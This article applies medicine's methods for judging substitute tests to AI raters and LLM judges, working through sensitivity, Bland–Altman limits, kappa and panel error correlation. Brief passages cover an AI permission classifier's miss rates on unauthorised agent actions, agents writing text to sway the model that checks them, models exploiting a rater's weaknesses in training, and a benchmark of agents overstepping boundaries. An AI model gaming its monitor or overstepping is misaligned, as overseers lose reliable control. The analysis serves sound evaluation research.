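# When an AI Rater Can Replace Human Judgment: Medicine's Standards for Substitute Tests Applied to AI Feedback

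## AI raters, human judgments and how medicine compares tests

An AI rater is an AI model that scores, compares or flags the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Papers also call it a verifier, an AI labeler or an LLM judge (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). Developers use AI raters because human judgment is slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work built at OpenAI, industry experts compared the work of AI models with that of human professionals, and each comparison took over an hour on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the comparisons. It was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They still recommended using the experts. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial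 Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, describes a version of the same 220 tasks in which three newer AI models do all the judging.

Any team with costly human judgments and a cheap AI rater must decide what evidence would justify replacing the humans. Agreement figures like 66% and 71% aren't enough, because they don't measure whether the rater's mistakes are random or always favour one kind of answer, or whether those mistakes would change any decision. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades, whenever someone proposes replacing an established test with a cheaper or gentler one. Its methods apply to AI raters surprisingly well, though not perfectly.

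### What people judge, and what the ratings are for

People who rate AI outputs mostly judge which of two answers is better, whether an answer is correct, whether it is harmful, or whether someone should look at it before anything else happens. The last question comes up with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to pause for its user's approval before running many commands. Since August 2026, an AI check called auto mode has made those decisions by default on several Claude Code plans.

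The same ratings can serve three purposes, and an error does different damage in each.

One purpose is measurement, as when a developer wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers or whether a new version passes more tasks than the old one. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that such rates directly inform decisions about releasing a model. Nobody acts on any single rating here, so errors matter only if they change the overall rate, which stays correct if a rater wrongly flags ten answers and wrongly passes ten others.

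When the goal is to find individual failures, each of those same twenty errors matters, because ten harmless answers are blocked and ten harmful ones are let through. Auto mode is an example of this use, and so is any filter that decides which conversations a safety team reads.

Ratings can also be used to train a model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes step by step. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give every answer a score r. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training then adjusts the original model to produce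 answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing its behavior too much.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses a language model instead of people to compare answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which the model reads two candidate answers, and the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" become the label, for example 0.6 and 0.4. Because the models tended to favour an answer for its position, the researchers asked twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. The labels then train a reward model as before. A shorter method skips the reward model and uses the AI rater's score for each answer, from 1 to 10, as the reward during training. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Human evaluators liked the resulting models about as much as those trained on human labels.

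### Replacement, triage and add-on

Medicine has standard terms for such a comparison. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), calls the new test the index test and the thing it should detect the target condition. The reference standard is the best available way to establish whether the condition is present. For an AI rater, the target condition might be "this answer is harmful". In place of a reference standard, researchers usually check the rater against human judgments, called the human reference.

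The evidence a new test needs depends on its intended role. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles and matches each to a study design.

A replacement test takes over entirely from the old one. Most centres replaced myelography (an injection of dye around the spinal cord followed by X-rays) with magnetic resonance imaging, which is simpler and safer. To justify a replacement, researchers compare both tests with the reference standard, preferably in the same patients. Sometimes they can save effort by giving the reference standard to only some patients. In one study of cervical disease, researchers compared smears with a virus test on self-collected swabs, and performed colposcopy (a close examination of the cervix, here the reference standard) only on women who tested positive on at least one of the two. This showed which test found more cases,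 although the researchers couldn't calculate how many each test missed. A team comparing an AI rater with hurried crowd workers could likewise send a careful expert only the answers that either had flagged.

Anthropic ran something close to a proper replacement study for auto mode, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, and partway through each one a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Because the experimenters had planted the commands, they knew the right answer without relying on the testers or the AI. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users would. The comparison also included no harmless commands, so it cannot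 show how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked a safe one.

Most studies of AI raters lack an independent correct answer against which to check both the AI and the human. They use the human ratings as both the old test and the reference standard, so every disagreement counts as an AI error, even when the human rater was wrong.

A triage test goes before the old test and determines who needs it. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short bedside check, and patients who test negative can skip the X-ray. A triage test may be less accurate than the old test. The danger is that it will clear patients whose condition the old test would have caught, so Bossuyt and colleagues suggest a study that verifies the diagnosis in just those patients. The AI counterpart is a rater that reads everything and passes only the items it flags to human reviewers.

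Claude Code's auto mode includes a triage step, with AI performing both the triage and the closer check that follows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that leans towards blocking, followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so a second stage of this kind can remove false alarms but cannot recover a case the first stage let through.

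An add-on test is used after the existing one. For example, doctors may reserve positron emission tomography, an expensive scan, for cancer patients whose ultrasound and computed tomography showed no distant spread. The extra scan can change the result only for patients in whom it finds something, so a study of it can verify the results of those patients alone. With AI outputs, human reviewers would go first, and an AI rater would then review the outputs they had passed. The team would check only the outputs the rater flagged and count how many flags were correct.

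The old test also needs to be described accurately. The testers in the later experiment were clicking through a long series of prompts, and they refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. An AI rater can beat tired reviewers by a wide margin and still be worse than attentive ones, so the gap between 89% and 13.6% does not contradict Anthropic's statement that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

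### The two-by-two table

Suppose an AI rater checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful according to the human reference. It flags 80% of the harmful answers and passes 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| AI rater passes | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the rater flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, 855 of 900, or 95%. Each is calculated from a column of the table, while the predictive values are calculated from its rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. A reviewer who receives the flags wants to know this figure. The negative predictive value is the share of passed answers that are harmless, 855 of 875, or about 98%.

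Accuracy combines all of the rater's correct judgments into one figure, here 935 of 1,000 answers, or 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a rater would score if it never flagged anything.

Youden's J, proposed in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950), avoids that problem. It measures how well a test separates the sick from the healthy as a single number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here J is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. The rater that never flags has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its J is zero. Any rater that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often also has a J of zero.

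J also has a direct meaning for measurement, which Collot and colleagues derive. The rate that a rater reports is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 10%, the rate measured by the rater above is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. For a second model with a true rate of 6%, the measured rate is 9.5%. The true difference is 4 percentage points, but the measured difference is 3, which is 4 times J. The measured difference always equals the true difference multiplied by J if the rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, which they may not be.

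Choosing a rater by accuracy can therefore mean choosing the worse one. Collot and colleagues compared two raters on 1,000 answers that included 83 safety violations. Rater A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while rater B caught 47 and raised 69. Rater B is more accurate, 90% to 85%, because most of the answers are harmless and it raised fewer false alarms on them. But rater A has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, and would show differences between models more clearly.

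Whether A is also the better choice for finding failures depends on how bad each kind of error is. A sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.7 gives the same J as the reverse, but a safety team would care which one it got. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that choosing a threshold by J implicitly weights the two kinds of error in a particular ratio. When 10% of answers are harmful, one missed harmful answer counts as much as nine false alarms. That ratio may be far too low for leaked passwords and too high for mild rudeness.

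The table also shows how much triage can help. Suppose human reviewers have time to read 125 of the 1,000 answers and recognise every harmful one they read. They would find 80 harmful answers by reading the 125 that the rater flagged, compared with 12 or 13 by reading 125 at random. If the rater's specificity were 80% instead of 95%, it would flag 260 answers, and the 125 that the reviewers had time to read would contain about 38 harmful ones. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, similarly found in a model of COVID-19 testing that using a rapid test first led to more detected cases when laboratory capacity was short, and that a high-specificity test increased detection the most.

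### Where the medical analogy is weaker

Some judgments of AI outputs are right or wrong whatever the rater thinks, just as a bone is fractured or not whatever the doctor thinks. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human experts checked answers against criteria such as computed values and required fields, and they agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. An AI rater could in principle be right about a computed value where an expert was wrong, and redoing the calculation would prove it.

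The experts in *GDPval* judged which work was better by weighing structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and when two of them disagreed, there was often no further fact that could settle it. The benchmark was designed to measure their preferences. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly define a correct answer as one that humans judge correct, and assume that a fixed procedure settles any disagreement. Sensitivity is then the share of human-approved answers that the AI rater also approves. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the AI rater is now predicting human opinion, so its sensitivity would be different if it were measured against a different group of people.

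An AI system's output can respond to the test, unlike a patient's blood. An agent that explains its actions may write something persuasive enough to affect the verdict of the model that checks it, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's messages before auto mode's classifier reads the record. The problem goes further in training, where a model that learns from a rater's scores may exploit the rater's weaknesses rather than improve, as Liu and colleagues warn.

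## Systematic error, random error and limits of agreement

Many AI raters give a number, such as a quality score from 1 to 10, instead of a verdict such as harmful or harmless. Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to these scores until someone chooses a cut-off. A team that wants to use the scores directly needs to know how much they usually differ from the scores people would give, and whether the differences follow a pattern.

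### The parts of a score

Any rater's score is the sum of four parts:

score = true value + constant offset + item-dependent lean + noise.

The constant offset is the same for every item, so a rater with an offset of +1 scores everything a point too high. The item-dependent lean varies with some feature of the item, as when a rater gives long answers an extra half point. Noise is the remaining error. If an answer deserves a 6 and gets 7.7, the error might consist of an offset of 1, a lean of 0.5 because the answer is long, and 0.2 of noise. Where no true value exists, as with matters of taste, the average score of many people can take its place.

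The offset and the lean together make up the systematic error, and the noise is the random error. Averaging many ratings reduces the noise but doesn't change the offset. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ratings has noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging 100 ratings cuts it to a tenth. Averaging removes a lean only if the upward and downward leans balance, and they won't if the rater favours length and the model being rated always writes long answers.

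Running an AI rater several times on the same item measures only the error that changes from run to run. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, an experiment on office work, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had an AI rater grade each document three times. On one task, 53% of the documents got the same score all three times, and scores for the rest varied by about 1 point out of 22 on average. But in a sample that people also graded, the AI's scores for that task were 4.2 points higher than theirs on average.

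### Correlation and agreement

Studies of AI raters often report the correlation between AI scores and human scores. A correlation of 1 means that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height. Suppose people give five answers the scores 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and an AI rater gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Every AI score is two points too high, but the correlation is still 1 because the formula subtracts each rater's average. The formula also divides by each rater's spread, so an AI rater giving 5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 8 would also have a correlation of 1, despite halving the differences between the answers.

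Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. If the human and the AI rater both report the true value plus independent noise, the correlation between their ratings is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of each rater's noise. With E = 1, a set of answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 gives a correlation of 0.8. A more uniform set with a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.5, even though the raters' noise is unchanged.

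Medical researchers used correlation in the same way when they compared a new measuring technique with an established one. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) asked instead whether the two techniques agree well enough for the new one to replace the old, and called correlation "misleading" for that purpose. More than 620 publications had cited the paper by the time they looked back on it in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1992).

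Some studies report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which partly solves the problem. In its absolute-agreement form it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + noise variance).

An offset between two raters increases the variance between raters, which lowers the ICC for absolute agreement. The ICC for consistency leaves that variance out and so ignores offsets, as ordinary correlation does, so it matters which form a paper uses. Both forms rise when the items are more varied, and neither shows whether a low value comes from an offset or from noise.

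### The Bland–Altman method

Bland and Altman's alternative uses the differences between the two sets of scores directly. Both raters score the same items. For each item, the researcher subtracts the human score from the AI score and also takes the average of the two scores, then plots the difference (vertical axis) against the average (horizontal axis). The mean of the differences, d, estimates the overall offset. If s is their standard deviation, the limits of agreement are

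d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s.

About 95% of the differences should lie between these limits if they roughly follow a bell curve. The researcher then compares the limits with the largest difference that would be acceptable in practice. Someone has to choose that figure before seeing the results, based on the decision at stake, because no statistical formula can provide it.

The horizontal axis shows the average because human scores contain errors too. An unusually high human score is often too high, so the AI score for that item will tend to be lower. Plotting differences against the human score would then show a downward slope even for two equally good raters. With the average on the axis, a slope appears only if one rater's scores are more spread out than the other's. Doctors face the same difficulty with quantities such as blood pressure, which they can rarely measure directly without risk to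 the patient, so they compare one indirect method with another.

The limits are estimates, each with a standard error of roughly 1.7s/√n. With 100 items and s = 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for each limit extends about half a point in either direction.

Limits of agreement can be wide because the human rater is inconsistent, even when the AI rater is good. In *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies* (1999), Bland and Altman stressed repeatability, which is how closely a method's repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Suppose a person rates the same answer on different days and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, while the AI rater's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with no other disagreement, the differences between the human's and the AI's scores would have a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, giving limits roughly 2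 points either side of the mean difference. If the observed standard deviation is 1.5, the remaining √(1.5² − 1.04²), or about 1.08, reflects lasting disagreement about particular items. A researcher needs the repeat ratings to tell how much of the 1.5 comes from the human's inconsistency.

The plain version of the method assumes that the offset and the spread are the same across the whole scale. When the plot shows otherwise, researchers can let the limits change with the score. The statistics software described in MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot* fits one line to the differences and a second line to the sizes of the leftover errors, and calculates

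limits at average score m = (b₀ ± 2.46c₀) + (b₁ ± 2.46c₁) × m,

where b₀ and b₁ describe the line through the differences, and c₀ and c₁ the line through the leftover errors. (The 2.46 is 1.96 multiplied by 1.25, which converts an average error size into a standard deviation.) Take an AI rater with b₀ = 2.2, b₁ = −0.3, c₀ = 0.4 and c₁ = 0. Around a score of 2, its limits are +0.6 to +2.6, and around 8 they are −1.2 to +0.8. It is far too kind to poor answers and about right on good ones. It also shrinks the gap between models, because a 2-point difference in human scores becomes a difference of about 1.5 in its own.

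### Single items and averages

Suppose two AI raters score answers on a ten-point scale, with decimals allowed. Rater A's scores are on average 1.0 point higher than the human scores, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. Rater B's scores match the human scores on average, but the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. Assume for now that each rater's differences are unrelated from one answer to the next.

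| AI score minus human score | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, 95% range | 0.41 to 1.59 | −2.94 to 2.94 |
| Single answer, after subtracting the mean difference | −0.59 to 0.59 | −2.94 to 2.94 |
| Average over 400 answers, 95% range | 0.97 to 1.03 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Average over 400 answers, after subtracting the mean difference | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.15 |

For single answers, rater A is clearly better once someone subtracts the extra point from its scores. If a company publishes only answers that score at least 7, rater B will pass about 9% of the answers that people would score 5, while the corrected rater A will pass almost none of them. Without the correction, rater A would routinely pass answers that people would score 6.2.

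Averaging over 400 answers divides the noise by √400, which is 20. Rater B's average then lies within 0.15 of the human average, while rater A's is still one point too high. A team that needs to report the average human score but has no human ratings to estimate the offset should prefer B. With a calibration set, it should prefer A and correct the offset as described in a later section.

A rater's offset is harmless in a comparison if that rater scores everything and the offset is the same throughout. If rater A scores 400 answers from each of two models, the extra point cancels, and its estimate of the difference between the models is within about 0.04 of the human estimate, compared with about 0.21 for rater B. The offset does matter when the scores are compared with something the rater didn't score, such as a fixed pass mark or last year's human ratings.

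The ICC would not have helped much in choosing between raters A and B. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the absolute-agreement ICC with the human scores is about 0.88 for A and 0.78 for B. A reader could not tell from these figures that A's scores need a constant subtracted, while B's need to be averaged over a large sample.

The case for rater B depends on the assumption that its differences are unrelated. If B gave every long answer 1.5 points too many and every short answer 1.5 too few, and the test set contained equal numbers of both, the mean difference would still be 0, the standard deviation 1.5 and the limits −2.94 to 2.94. But a model that wrote only long answers would get an average 1.5 points too high, however many answers the team collected. The limits of agreement cannot distinguish this bias from unrelated differences. To find it, a researcher has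 to plot the differences against features such as length, language or which model wrote the answer.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) shows how much averaging can help. People rated 300 responses from 25 models on five traits, including how cautious, bold and wordy each response was, and a panel of up to three AI raters rated the same responses. For single responses, the correlation between human and AI ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, and the ICC from 0.12 to 0.51. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.78. Much of the disagreement about single responses came from the human raters, whose ICC with one another was only 0.18 to 0.43, which limited how closely an AI rater could agree with them.

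These figures don't measure offsets, and correlations across only 25 models are imprecise. Contreras also chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of AI scores, which raises the correlations.

The same data also seem to contain a systematic error, which averaging does not remove. Across the 25 models, the AI panel's ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual number of words, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras takes this as evidence that AI raters respond to length far more than people do. But noise in the human ratings may explain much of the difference. The human averages for wordiness had a reliability of only 0.31, an estimate of how closely they would match averages from a fresh set of ratings. This noise weakens any correlation, and the standard correction, dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, raises the human correlation to about 0.79.

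### Offsets that change with the item

An offset cancels only if it is constant. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which tests how well models handle 30 languages, measured the offset between a panel of AI raters and human experts. In the test, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three AI raters from different companies score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists checked this panel by scoring 300 of the results without seeing the AI scores. The panel's average and the linguists' average had a correlation of 0.78, and the panel scored 0.21 points lower.

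Burkert and colleagues argue that this offset cannot affect the ranking of models, because the same panel scores all of them. This holds if the panel is equally strict with each model, but its strictness varied with the language. The panel scored 0.29 points below the linguists for the languages best represented in training data, 0.35 below for a middle group, and no differently for the least represented. The panel therefore understates the gap between the best and least represented languages by about 0.3 points. That error is small next to the gap of around 2 points between the major European languages and the lowest-scoring ones, so the finding that models translate the least represented languages badly still holds. A claim that the gap had narrowed by a quarter of a point since an earlier year would be much less safe if the earlier scores came from humans.

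The correlation of 0.78 also makes the panel's scores look more accurate for a single translation than they are. The mean absolute difference between the panel's and the linguists' scores was 0.69 points. If the differences were roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation was about 0.84 and the limits of agreement were about −1.9 to +1.4. A panel score of 3 would then be compatible with a human average from 1.6 to 4.9 on the 1-to-5 scale. Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of results from each part of the scale, whereas most translations in everyday use score near the top. They describe this as a stricter test than everyday use, but the wider spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach.

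In the office-work experiment by Farach and colleagues, the offset was far larger, and the main conclusion depended on the offset cancelling out. The participants were 388 employees of the clothing company Gap, all with access to Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. In one task, pairs of colleagues wrote a plan for adopting AI. Half of the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half had to talk the plan through and then let Copilot draft it from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the plans out of 22. The pairs told to draft from a transcript averaged 10.7 points, and the pairs who worked however they liked averaged 15.6. However, many of the pairs told to use a transcript could not carry out the procedure as intended.

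Eight trained people then graded a sample of documents from this task and from a second, individual task. The AI rater's scores were on average 4.9 points higher than theirs, about as large as the effect under study. It ranked the documents much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for the plans and 0.58 for the individual task. Yet weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was −0.40 with one set of human raters and −0.21 with the other, which would mean that the AI rater agreed with people less often than expected by chance.

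Generous scoring alone should not produce those negative values. In the most common version of weighted kappa, an offset between the two sets of scores moves the result towards zero but cannot change its sign, which is positive whenever the scores rise together. The negative values may therefore come from how the analysis handled the scores, so the mean difference and the rank correlations are safer to rely on.

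Farach and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how far the AI scores exceeded the human ones, which suggests that the offset cancelled. The check was weak because two people had fully graded only 61 documents, although the human scores did favour the same group. Length is a more serious worry. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of words, and the pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 in the other group. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between the groups from 4.96 to 3.34 points. That adjustment could be too large, since some of the longer plans were presumably better because they contained more. But if the AI rater gives long documents higher scores regardless of quality, this part of its error favours one group and does not cancel.

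The researchers also had a larger model, GPT-4o, grade 176 of the documents. The two models' scores for a document typically differed by about 1.8 points, but their correlation was 0.92, and the smaller model scored only 0.34 points higher on average. Someone who checked the smaller model against GPT-4o would have found excellent agreement and missed nearly all of the smaller model's upward bias.

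### Why adding more AI raters helps so little

A common remedy for an unreliable rater is to use a panel, as in *M-GATE* or the three-model version of *GDPval* run by Artificial Analysis. Averaging the ratings or taking a majority vote should cancel many of the raters' individual mistakes, but fewer if the raters make mistakes on the same items.

Suppose a panel has k raters whose errors all have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r across items. The variance of the panel's average error is

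σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For n independent raters the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine raters count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.5, a thousand raters count as fewer than two independent ones.

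Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had already answered, and the majority answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Five models were worth almost 2 votes, and no number of such models would be worth more than about 2.6.

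The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of nine equally accurate models that made their mistakes independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of sentences, the best single model was right more often than the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one and 91.2% to 88.7% on the other. A team can use the best model instead only if it has enough human labels to identify it.

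All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate of unanimous mistakes would have been about 0.02%. Mixing developers barely reduced the error correlation, which was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving the more accurate models more weight. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

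Ambiguous sentence pairs can make r look too high, because when the human majority is narrow, nine models that share a sensible minority reading all count as wrong together. Many of the pairs may be ambiguous, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a prompt, it was worth 2.0. By a similar calculation, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, so people share errors too, but less. The nine models are no longer the newest, and r might be higher or lower for a current panel. A team can estimate r for its own panel with a few hundred human labels, since Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items.

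The formula leaves out any offset the raters share, because r is a correlation and offsets don't change it. If nine raters are each a point too generous, their average is also a point too generous, even if r is 0.

When the aim is to measure an average, rating more answers usually helps more than adding raters. Rater B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, so its average over 400 answers has a standard error of 0.075. Nine similar raters whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 would reduce that to 0.051 on the same 400 answers. With the same number of ratings, one rater could score 3,600 answers and reach 0.025. Errors that the nine raters share on one answer can still cancel across many answers, provided that the errors don't all favour the same model. When the aim is to judge each answer correctly, rating more answers doesn't help, and the panel still has only two effective votes on each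 one.

### Short scales and ties

Bland and Altman developed their method for measurements that can take almost any value, but most AI raters use short scales. On a scale from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, a difference can take only nine values, from −4 to 4, and dozens of items may lie on a single point of the plot. A bell curve then describes the differences poorly, and limits such as −1.4 to 1.4 imply precision that the scale doesn't have.

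One alternative is to report how often the scores match exactly or fall within one point of each other. In *M-GATE*, two AI raters gave the same score 59% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time, compared with 51% and 79% for two linguists. Another alternative is the rank-based version in MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, which uses ranks or quantiles and does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve or have a constant spread. A simple form is the range containing the middle 95% of the observed differences. It needs plenty of data, because with 300 items only seven or eight differences lie beyond each limit.

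When a rater gives many documents the same score at the end of a scale, those scores can't show which document is better, and no choice of limits can fix that. In the individual task of the Gap experiment, the AI rater gave 68% of the documents the full 20 points. In the sample that people also graded, it averaged 17.3 points and they averaged 11.8. If people would score one document 10 and another 15, and the AI rater gives both 20, its errors are 10 and 5 points. Subtracting its average error from both scores leaves the two documents tied.

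Relevance judgments, which researchers use to test search engines, often record only whether or not a document is relevant to a query. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) adapted the Bland–Altman plot to such data by plotting agreement instead of scores. They took about 20,600 query-document pairs labeled by human assessors and four AI raters, and sorted them into groups with similar meaning. They then calculated how well the AI and human labels agreed for each query, and plotted the pairs that belonged to a group separately from those that fit no group. For GPT-4o, the mean difference was larger and the limits were wider among the pairs that belonged to a group. Because the plots show only agreement, they don't show whether an AI rater was too lenient or too strict.

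Disagreement was concentrated in particular groups, most often around queries that asked for a definition. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the AI raters rejected passages about Medicare's coverage of CPAP and BiPAP breathing machines, which the human assessors had accepted. For a query about "nonconformity in earth science", they took the geological term to mean social rebellion. Mohtadi and Demartini ranked queries by how much the agreement varied from group to group. That variation can also be large by chance when a group contains only a few documents. But the misreadings are clearly systematic errors, and more documents on the same query would only repeat them.

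## Yes-or-no judgments and rare failures

When raters only sort answers into harmful and harmless, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which they agree. That share means little when harmful answers are rare. Suppose people have judged 1,000 answers and found 20 harmful. An AI rater that never flags anything agrees with them on the other 980, or 98%. A rater that flags ten of the harmful answers and nothing else agrees on 99%, but it misses the other ten. A rater that catches 18 of the harmful answers but also flags 30 harmless ones agrees on only 96.8%, less than the rater that never flags anything.

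| | Approves everything | Cautious rater | Eager rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, of 20 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Harmless answers flagged, of 980 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement | 98% | 99% | 96.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for the matches that would happen by chance. For the cautious rater, the observed agreement P_o is 0.99. The chance agreement P_e is how often two raters would agree if each flagged answers at random, but as often as before. People flagged 2% of the answers and the rater flagged 1%, so both would flag 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of them and both would pass 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, which makes P_e 0.9704. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

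κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.99 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704) ≈ 0.66.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The rater that approves everything gets 0, so kappa is better than plain agreement in that respect. But a widely used scale calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and the cautious rater falls in that range even though it misses half the harm. The eager rater scores lower than the cautious one, although it misses only a tenth of the harm.

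Kappa also depends heavily on how common the failures are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 verdicts were "yes". When the researchers changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

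The same thing happens to an AI rater whose accuracy stays fixed. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, its kappa is 0.87 if half of the answers are harmful, 0.81 if 10% are, 0.52 at 2% and 0.05 at 0.1%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

κ = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)],

where p is the share of answers that people flag, q is the share that the rater flags and J is Youden's J. If p and q are equal, kappa equals J. But when harmful answers become very rare, the rater still flags about 3% of everything by mistake, so q stays near 0.03 while p shrinks towards zero, and kappa shrinks with it. A kappa of 0.5 on one data set may therefore reflect a better rater than a kappa of 0.8 on another.

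Rarity can't explain a negative kappa, however, because everything in the formula except J is positive, so kappa is negative only when J is. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of programming agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the low values mostly to rarity, but for kappa to be negative, Gemini must have flagged a smaller share of the items that people marked as violations than of the other items. Most likely, it and the annotators never flagged the same item. With so few violations, that could be bad luck, but these results give no reason to trust Gemini's judgments on those two types.

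Some researchers respond to the problem by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, for its human annotators. PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) is just twice the raw agreement, minus one. The rater that approves everything would score 0.96 on PABAK and 0.98 on AC1, so both measures, like raw agreement, give a high score to a rater that catches no failures. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each verdict, which shows where raters disagree. In their dog data, agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

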